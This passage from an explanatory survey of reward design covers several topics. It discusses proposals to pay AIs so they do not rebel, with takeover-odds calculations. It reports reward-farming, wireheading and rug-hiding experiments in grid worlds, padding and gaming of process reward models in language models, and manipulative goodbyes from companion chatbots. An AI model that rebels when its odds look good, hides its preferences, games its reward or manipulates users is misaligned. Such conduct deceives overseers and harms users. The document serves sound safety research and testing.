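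If the AI values its favourite cheap outcome at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0, it values S at 0.99. The developers repeat this for different kinds of task, then provide S whenever the AI appears to cooperate. An AI whose preferences are all cheap to satisfy should then rebel only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the probability it gives to receiving S. If it is 90 percent sure of receiving S, it needs a chance of success of about 89 percent. If it is only 50 percent sure, it needs about 50 percent.

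Redwood thinks the biggest obstacle is probably finding out what an AI wants. The AI may doubt that the offer is genuine, or expect disapproval if it admits to wanting rewards. When Redwood tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences, and in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. Two conversations are too few to learn much from. The procedure also works only for preferences that developers can satisfy separately on each task. They can't run repeated honest experiments on an AI that wants them to store its weights permanently, because in the end they either store them or don't.

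A satisfied AI might also put less effort into its work. More training could restore its effort, but might do so by making it want more, so that small payments no longer satisfied it. Redwood also warns about an AI whose unintended motives are a mix of 90 percent easily satisfied ones and 10 percent ambitious ones. Once the easily satisfied motives are met, the ambitious ones drive its behavior wherever it expects not to get caught.

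Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that payments work even if their goals are ambitious. The idea is to make resources worth less and less to an AI as it gets more of them, according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the value levels off. The ceiling is 1, and with α = 0.01 an AI with a few hundred dollars is already close to it. Suppose this AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay it as promised. An offer of $394 is enough to make it cooperate, which at a 10 percent yearly discount rate is about 10 cents a day. If its value rose in proportion to its resources, people would have to offer it most of the universe.

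A fairly broad range of α would work. If α were ten thousand times smaller, the necessary offer would be about $3.94 million, which people might still be able to afford for a very capable AI. But an AI that is too cautious may prefer a small theft that is likely to succeed. Given a choice between a 51 percent chance of being paid $394 for cooperating and a 99 percent chance of stealing $10, an AI with α = 0.01 cooperates, but a more cautious one with α = 0.1 steals the $10. No payment works once the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay.

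Under this formula, the AI can also be "satisfied" in one sense but not another. It always prefers a little more wealth if the extra is free, so nothing ever satisfies it by the standard of *If Anyone Builds It*. But it will not take a serious risk to get more, which is what matters for Redwood's and Forethought's purposes.

### Where the disagreement lies

Neither Redwood nor Forethought thinks payments will restrain an AI that is certain to win. Redwood says its proposal does not scale indefinitely, and that a vastly superhuman AI would probably take control unless it were mostly aligned with people.

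Suppose an AI's easily satisfied preferences are worth 90 points to it, and taking over would add 10 more by satisfying its ambitious ones. It is 90 percent sure of receiving what it was promised for cooperating, which is worth 99 percent of the 90 points. Cooperating is then worth about 80 points, so the AI rebels if its chance of success is above 80 percent. If satisfying the ambitious preferences would add 900 points instead, a chance of about 8 percent is enough. The first disagreement is over which of these AIs training will produce. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts many strange preferences, at least one of them extremely ambitious. Redwood Research thinks it quite plausible that most of what goes wrong will come from AIs wanting good scores.

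The second disagreement is over timing. Redwood hopes for a period in which AI systems are capable enough to help with the hardest safety research but still likely to fail if they rebel. Satisfying them during that period would be worthwhile even if it stopped working later. *If Anyone Builds It* expresses doubt that restraint could survive in an AI able to develop miracle cures, which leaves little room for such a period.

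Nobody has measured how strong an AI's ambitious preferences are, and an AI that had them would have a reason to hide them. Redwood's proposal takes few enough resources to be worth trying on systems whose misbehavior people can still catch, but success there would be little evidence that it would work on the systems *If Anyone Builds It* warns about.

### Target ranges

One design gives an AI system needs like those of Keramati and Gutkin's animals. Each need has a target, and the agent's score drops by the square of the distance from that target, whether above or below it. For goals with no natural limit, such as keeping supplies in stock, the score instead rises with diminishing returns, for example as the logarithm of the amount. At each step, the agent predicts what every quantity would be after each possible action, adds up the scores and takes the action with the highest total.

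For example, a robot might look after a greenhouse that is 4 degrees below its target temperature and 1 unit below its target soil moisture. If it loses the square of each gap, its score is −16 − 1 = −17. Warming the greenhouse by a degree gains 7 points and raising the moisture by a unit gains 1, so the robot deals with the worse problem first. Once the temperature is right, another degree loses a point, whereas a robot that earned a point for every degree would keep heating until the plants died. Each extra bag of compost also adds less than the one before, with the eleventh adding about 0.1 points and the hundred-and-first about 0.01.

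This limits how far the robot pushes the temperature, but not how certain it tries to become that the temperature is right. It is still maximising a score, even though that score has a ceiling, so it will keep checking the thermometer and guarding the door unless checking has some downside for it. The compost score has no ceiling, so the total has no maximum either, but the incentive to keep adding compost is weak. Going from a thousand bags to a million adds 6.9 points, less than the robot gains by correcting a 3-degree error.

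The targets also have to be right. If the designer sets a target of 30 degrees in a greenhouse that can barely reach 25, going from 24 to 25 gains 11 points, and the robot will let the moisture drift 3 units off target to get there. Anyone who wants the robot out of the way can draw it to the far end by opening a window there. Some choices also do not allow a balance, as when two greenhouses need the only heater on the same night. As with Metoyer's agents, the right score does not guarantee that an agent learns the right behaviour.

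### Aiming for an average

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces maximising the task's score with meeting an *aspiration*, a value or range of values that the expected total should have. An expected total above the aspiration is as much a failure as one below it. An agent that aims for a 95 percent chance of a clean room would fail if it hired guards to raise the chance to 99.9 percent.

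For a single quantity, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent can still reach from each state and after each action.
2. Give each action its own aspiration, which is the agent's present one, moved to the nearest reachable value if that action cannot achieve it.
3. Choose one action freely. If its aspiration is too low or too high, choose a second that errs the other way, and pick between them at random with probabilities that make the average right.
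4. After acting, place the new aspiration at the same relative position in the new state's range as the old one had in the action's range. Repeat until the task ends.

SatisfIA, the research project behind the algorithm, illustrates it with an agent that shops for apples. The agent can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that has a one-third chance of arriving too late. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples. On average, the agent can get 3 to 6 apples by walking, 2 to 4 by taking the bus, and none by staying at home.

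Suppose the agent's aspiration is 1 apple. The nearest value it can reach by taking the bus is 2, and staying at home gives 0, so it flips a fair coin to choose between them. If it takes the bus and arrives in time, its aspiration is at the bottom of the market's range, so it buys one pack. On average, it gets ½ × ⅔ × 3 = 1 apple. Dima and colleagues prove that the method always works if the agent's model of the world is correct and the original aspiration is achievable. They also assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent never returns to an earlier one, which a designer can ensure by including the time in the state.

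The method also works for several quantities at once. For example, the agent might be told to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. For *d* quantities, it calculates the results of *d* + 1 reference plans. These results are the corners of a region the agent can certainly reach, such as a triangle when there are two quantities. At each step, it shifts the set of acceptable results, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what each candidate action can achieve. It then works out how to mix the actions, giving the freely chosen one as much weight as possible.

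The main attraction of a goal that can be satisfied is that it gives the agent more plans to choose from. Usually only one or very few plans maximise a score, and they may be extreme. Many plans reach a moderate average score, so the agent can choose a cautious one.

But an agent can meet a target on average even if every individual outcome misses it. The shopper who wanted one apple may come home with none or three. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent asked to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, which could meet its aspiration by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The four steps are meant to avoid this by favouring intermediate actions, but they do not rule it out, so the project adds safety criteria for choosing among actions.

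Simple criteria did not work well. In one example, the agent has a week to end up with 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A rule that kept its aspirations near the middle of the reachable range made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A rule that favoured moderate changes made it do nothing for four days, so it had to harvest the maximum on the last two. Both rules covered only one step ahead. The researchers now prefer criteria that cover more steps, such as how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it tried. They advise against strictly minimising even these, because that would bring back the maximising they wanted to avoid. They have also set aside Armstrong's problem, in which an agent meets its aspiration by getting another agent to maximise.

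An aspiration limits farming but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If a designer asks the cleaning robot for three cleanings in a room with one mess, it has to spill twice. If the designer asks for one cleaning, the robot can clean the room and then spill, because its aspiration doesn't cover the state of the floor afterwards. The designer can solve both problems by using two quantities, asking for at least a 95 percent chance that the room is clean at the end of the shift and an expected number of spills of zero. Because the number of spills can't be negative, its expected value is zero only if the robot never spills.

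## Testing whether trained agents do what the calculation predicts

The calculations so far concern the best plan under a given reward. Training does not always find that plan, so a designer also has to watch what the trained agent does. If it farms, the problem may be the reward or the training, and changing the reward will not help if only the training is at fault.

The boat in CoastRunners is the best-known case of a faulty reward. In the original account, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI says it had assumed that the game's score would reflect how well a player raced. But circling the lagoon earned the boat more than completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) therefore says that rewarding the boat for hitting targets changed the best policy to going in circles. The boat did what a calculation would have predicted, and a better learning algorithm would have made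 it circle more reliably. OpenAI suggested changing what the agent learned from, for example by having it imitate human players, most of whom try to finish.

### Farming that did not pay

Metoyer tested agents in two small grid worlds, using a reward that favoured finishing. In DoorKey, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Finishing earned up to 1 point, and slower finishes earned less.

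The agents also had three needs: to see new views, to grasp objects and to operate doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5, grew by a fixed amount at every step and fell when the matching event happened. For example, picking up the key reduced the grasping need to zero. The agents earned the drive-reduction reward, which had a ceiling of 0.75. But an agent could drop the key, let the need grow and pick the key up again.

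Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts a policy to favour actions that turned out better than expected. Most settings had 20 training runs, which differed only in their random numbers. He counted a run as farming if the agent had not learned the task and averaged more than five rewarded repeats per episode. He wrote down his predictions before each round of tests (pre-registration) and reported the 9 of his 23 hypotheses that the results did not support.

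In DoorKey, farming became more common as the needs grew faster.

| Need growth per step | Steps for a neglected need to reach 1 | Runs that farmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/640 | 320 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 80 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 30 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 15 | 18 of 20 |

The difference between 4 and 9 runs could be chance, but the overall rise is hard to dismiss.

The farming agents earned less reward than they could have by finishing the task. Metoyer tested nine that had trained with an even faster growth rate, 1/20, on 200 layouts of the task. Their average return was −0.94, and their highest return in the 1,749 episodes they failed to finish was −0.54. He then searched for the shortest solution to each layout and scored it and a few variations with the same reward code. The best solution to each layout returned at least 0.97, which is more than any agent can get without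 finishing.

The farmers did so badly because they looked after only one of their needs. Their door need stayed at 1 and their need for new views at about 0.93. Those two needs alone give a drive of 1 + 0.93², or about 1.86. An agent whose drive rises from 0.75 to at least 1.86 loses at least 1.1 points before discounting, however often it picks up the key.

Metoyer's search used the whole map, while the agents saw only a seven-by-seven area, so they may not have been able to find the best plans. They could still learn to finish with this limited view, as the other 11 of the 20 runs did at a growth rate of 1/40.

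A routine training setting made a large difference to whether agents farmed. PPO calculates an *advantage* for each action, which measures how much better things went than the agent had estimated. Many engineers normalize the advantages, rescaling them within each small batch of experience so that every batch has the same average and spread. At a growth rate of 1/40, across three sizes of need reward, 27 of 60 runs farmed with normalization on, while all 60 runs with it off learned to finish and none farmed. Metoyer had not predicted this, but he registered it as a prediction for the next round, in which 9 of 20 runs farmed with normalization and none of 20 did without it.

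In KeyCorridor, he expected 12 of 20 runs at the fastest growth rate to end up farming, but none did. Farming did appear early in training, when the typical run at that rate peaked at about 28 pick-ups per episode, compared with about 6 for agents that earned only the task reward. By the end, the typical run was down to between 1 and 2, and every run had learned to finish. If someone had stopped training early and deployed the agent, it might have farmed.

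Metoyer also tried an uncapped bonus, which gave a fixed reward for every pick-up or door movement, including repeats. With normalization off, all 20 runs farmed it. They picked up objects about 297 times per episode and earned about 77 points from the bonus, while finishing was worth at most 1. Like the boat, these agents got more reward by farming than they would have by finishing. The agents that farmed under the capped reward would have got more by finishing, so a designer who calculated that finishing was best could still have trained an agent that farmed.

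### A formula that failed

Metoyer tried to predict these training failures with an index of temptation, E, which multiplies the size of the need reward by the discounted drive that an agent saves by regrabbing the key repeatedly instead of picking it up once. E depends on the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the reward. If the index were right, two settings with the same E would produce about the same amount of farming, even if those three values differed.

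| Setting | E | Farming runs predicted, of 10 | Farming runs observed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth 1/40, γ = 0.99 | 0.764 | 2 to 8 | 7 |
| The same, with γ = 0.95 | 0.281 | 0 to 2 | 7 |
| The same, with half the need reward | 0.382 | 0 to 1 | 3 |
| Growth 1/80 | 0.593 | 1 to 4 | 0 |
| Growth 1/80, with a larger need reward | 0.764 | 2 to 8 | 0 |
| Growth 1/20 | 0.870 | 6 to 10 | 10 |

(This round used a looser definition of farming. One of the ten agents in the last row also finished its task.)

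The calculation predicted that heavier discounting would sharply reduce farming, but it made no difference to the trained agents. It also predicted that raising the need reward at the slower growth rate would bring farming back, which didn't happen. The thresholds for finishing or prolonging a job depend on the discount factor, but they describe the best plan, and an agent that hasn't found that plan need not change its behaviour at the same points.

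Another possible explanation was that agents settle into farming before they have ever found the goal. Metoyer tested this by starting agents in the room with the goal early in training. If this were right, the number of runs with farming should have dropped to 4 or fewer out of 20. Agents farmed in ten runs, compared with nine without the head start. The farming is still unexplained.

### Resetting a need

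In other runs, Metoyer gave the agents an action that set all three needs to zero. Using this action instead of farming is a form of tampering that researchers often call *wireheading*.

With the reset available, 2 of 80 runs learned DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. Again, the trained agents' behaviour was not optimal under the reward. They got a return of about 0.7, while the best plans Metoyer found use the reset once or twice and then finish the task, for a return of at least 1.46.

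The agents acted almost at random rather than pressing the button constantly. In two of the four DoorKey settings, they used the reset less often than an agent choosing at random would have. Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task. He suspects that an agent acting almost at random already collects nearly all the reward available from the needs, so the occasional reward for reaching the goal makes little difference, but he has not tested this.

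Deducting points for each use of the reset solved the problem. In one DoorKey setting, the number of successful runs out of 20 rose from 1 with no deduction to 3 with a deduction of 0.01 points and 20 with a deduction of 0.1. Metoyer had expected only 3 successes at 0.1. The calculation was more accurate than his forecast, since on a simplified grid the best plan stops using the reset at a deduction of about 0.011. A random agent uses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, so a deduction of 0.1 would lose it about 9 points, far more than it could earn by meeting its needs.

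These results come from one learning algorithm on two small tasks. The software also failed to register door movements during the first episode of each parallel copy of the environment, and Metoyer says the surviving records don't show how much this mattered. The flaw could hardly explain a difference between 2 and 71 runs, since both groups trained with it, but it makes the exact farming counts less reliable.

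### Dirt under the rug

A cleaning robot can also fail without making any dirt. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a five-by-five room with four pieces of dirt, a bin and a supply of rugs. A simple sensor counts the squares that look clean. The agent can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time or cover it with a rug, and the sensor counts the square as clean either way.

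Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 layouts. The one that covered dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and put nothing in the bin. The other, which binned dirt as intended, scored 23.9 and binned 3.6 pieces on average. Since covering takes one action and binning takes a trip, an agent that earns reward only from the sensor has no reason to use the bin. The trained agent scored 23, covered two pieces and binned none.

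Osei then penalized covering dirt and ending the shift with undelivered dirt in hand, and added recordings of honest cleaning to the training. The retrained agent scored 23 again, covered nothing and put two of the four pieces in the bin. Osei writes that it had also stopped abandoning dirt. But the paper's tally shows one penalty and no covering, so the agent must have ended the shift holding a piece. Each result comes from one agent on one fixed layout.

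The robot with the rugs cannot spill anything, so counting its repeats would not reveal its fault, which shows up only when somebody lifts a rug. A test of any agent that might farm also needs to check whether the job has been done, because a low number of repeats is a good result only if it has.

### Language models that earn reward by the step

Some training of language models to solve mathematics problems uses a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each step of a written solution. If the training adds up these scores, the model can accumulate reward by working on a problem without solving it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that training on such a sum collapsed after about 25 updates. The models learned to write out their thinking about a problem but never solve it.

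One of their examples shows why. In a nine-step solution, the first three steps only planned the work and scored about 2.7 in total. The six steps that carried out the plan scored about −0.2 in total because some contained mistakes, so the model would have scored more by stopping after the plan.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score of any step, so that writing more steps could no longer raise the total. Training then stayed stable for more than 200 updates. But stopping early still earns a higher score under this rule, since the plan alone would score about 0.75 and the full solution −0.7. At around update 270, the models began giving empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scoring model, which rates each step without information about whether anything follows. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems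 kept training stable.

The exact reward formula can determine whether a model pads its work or cuts it short. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) based 40 percent of the reward on the share of correct steps. A five-step solution with one mistake has a share of 80 percent, and adding 15 trivial correct steps raises it to 95 percent. The models did much the same, splitting simple operations into needless steps. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, they wrote the whole solution as a single step. When the format rules were loose, they also appended unrelated problems that they had already solved, and the scoring model graded those instead. This is fairly close to the textbook example of a cleaning robot that brings in dirt so that it can clean it up.

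*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a plainer case of repetition. The researchers trained a model to judge answers and rewarded it for writing critiques that resembled human ones. After long training, it wrote the same critique again and again. Its reward for critiques rose while its judgements got worse. The researchers then had the scoring model check for repeated arguments first.

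Capping the reward can make such padding harmless without removing it. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), an agent earns 0.1 points for each call to an outside tool, such as a search engine, up to 1 point. It gains 1 point for succeeding and loses 1 for failing. An agent that fails after ten calls ends with 0, while one that succeeds without any calls gets 1. But an agent that succeeds after ten calls gets 2, so it still has a reason to make ten calls when two would be enough.

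All of these models followed their reward, and none of the results requires a model that values having an unsolved problem. A model that had only learned that planning scores well would write the same unfinished solutions. Repetition can also be unrelated to reward. *DeLoop* (2026) studied a small language model, Qwen3-8B, which in about 70 percent of tasks proposed a tool call it had already made. Blocking the repeated calls and returning the earlier result did not change how often it tried to repeat them, so it seems to have been stuck.

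### Companions that delay a goodbye

A companion app depends on users who want company. Its maker usually earns money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so it has a reason to keep conversations going. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, sent a farewell in each conversation and classified the reply.

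On five of the apps, an average of 37 percent of replies used emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or begging them to stay. Rates ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and sent each one of six scripted replies. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra time and messages. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative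 reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go. In a later experiment, the same tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers even if each chat lasts longer.

The experiment shows how the replies affect people, but it can't show why a companion would send them, because the researchers wrote the script. The audit shows that real apps send them, but not whether the cause is training on how long users stay, the company's instructions or imitation of clingy characters in fiction. Flourish differs from the rest, which suggests that design matters, but one such app isn't enough to show which part of the design is responsible.

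General-purpose chatbots behave similarly. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models for nine kinds of harmful social behaviour. One is the engagement hook, defined as any tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. Failure rates ranged from 13.8 percent of checks for Grok 4.7 to 67.3 percent for Grok 3, which was released 19 months earlier. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6 percent. These totals cover all nine behaviours, and flattery and failing to disclose being an AI were among the most common, so they are weak evidence about hooks in particular. Huang and colleagues also chose messages that had drawn bad replies from older models, which makes the rates higher than in ordinary use. The lower rate for the newer Grok model suggests that developers can reduce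 this kind of behaviour when they try.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Either the user or the chatbot could have sent the message, and a user already absorbed in a conversation is likely both to write such messages and to stay. The logs are not enough to distinguish this from an effect of the chatbot's replies.

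A companion can also keep users talking without keeping them lonely. To show that it preserves the need it serves, researchers would have to find that its replies make users' loneliness last longer. The studies of farewells and chat logs did not show this, and they did not test whether preserving the need is the companion's goal. That would require something like the doormat test. Researchers could let the model choose between advice that would help a user make friends and a reply that would bring the user back tomorrow, then train copies of it with and without a reward for return visits and compare their choices.

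### A test procedure

A designer who controls the reward and the training can do better than an outside auditor. Metoyer's experiments suggest a procedure, which the designer can improve by avoiding his mistakes.

1. **Calculate the best policy.** Find the return from finishing in the real environment, with the real reward code, and compare it with the return from the best cycle. The plans should include some that finish after a repeat or two. At the fastest growth rate in DoorKey, the best solution Metoyer found dropped the key and picked it up again once on 199 of 200 layouts, so a single repeat is no sign of farming.

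2. **Vary the rate at which needs return.** Train separate agents at several rates, from no return at all to faster than the designer expects in use. A test of DoorKey at a rate of 1/160 alone would have found no farming. Each rate needs many runs, since even 0 farming runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 17 percent. The episodes should run to their full length, because an agent that is postponing the job until a deadline looks like one that will never do it.

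3. **Count repeats per episode, and compare them with a control.** The control is an agent that earns nothing for repeats. Metoyer's limit of five repeats twice labelled agents as farmers when they had simply failed to learn. In one DoorKey setting, agents that earned only the task reward picked objects up between five and six times per episode, just by wandering about for hundreds of steps. Dividing by the length of the episode helps, and so does watching a few recordings.

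4. **Compare the agent's return with that of finishing.** This separates a bad reward from bad training. The designer also has to check the job itself, by some means other than the signal that produces the reward.

| Repeats, compared with the control | Return, compared with finishing | Job done? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more | Higher | No | The reward favours farming, as with the boat |
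| Many more | Lower | No | Training failed, as with Metoyer's farmers |
| About the same | Lower | No | The agent has not learned the task |
| About the same | As high or higher | No | The reward has another loophole, such as a rug |
| About the same | About the same | Yes | None found |

In the first and fourth rows, the designer should rewrite the reward and repeat the calculation. In the second and third, the reward may be fine, and the designer should check the training settings, the length of training and any easy source of reward that competes with the task.

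A repair needs the same tests as the original setup, including on versions of the task where nothing seemed wrong. Turning off advantage normalization ended the farming in DoorKey. But agents trained on the task reward alone then solved DoorKey in none of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 with normalization on.
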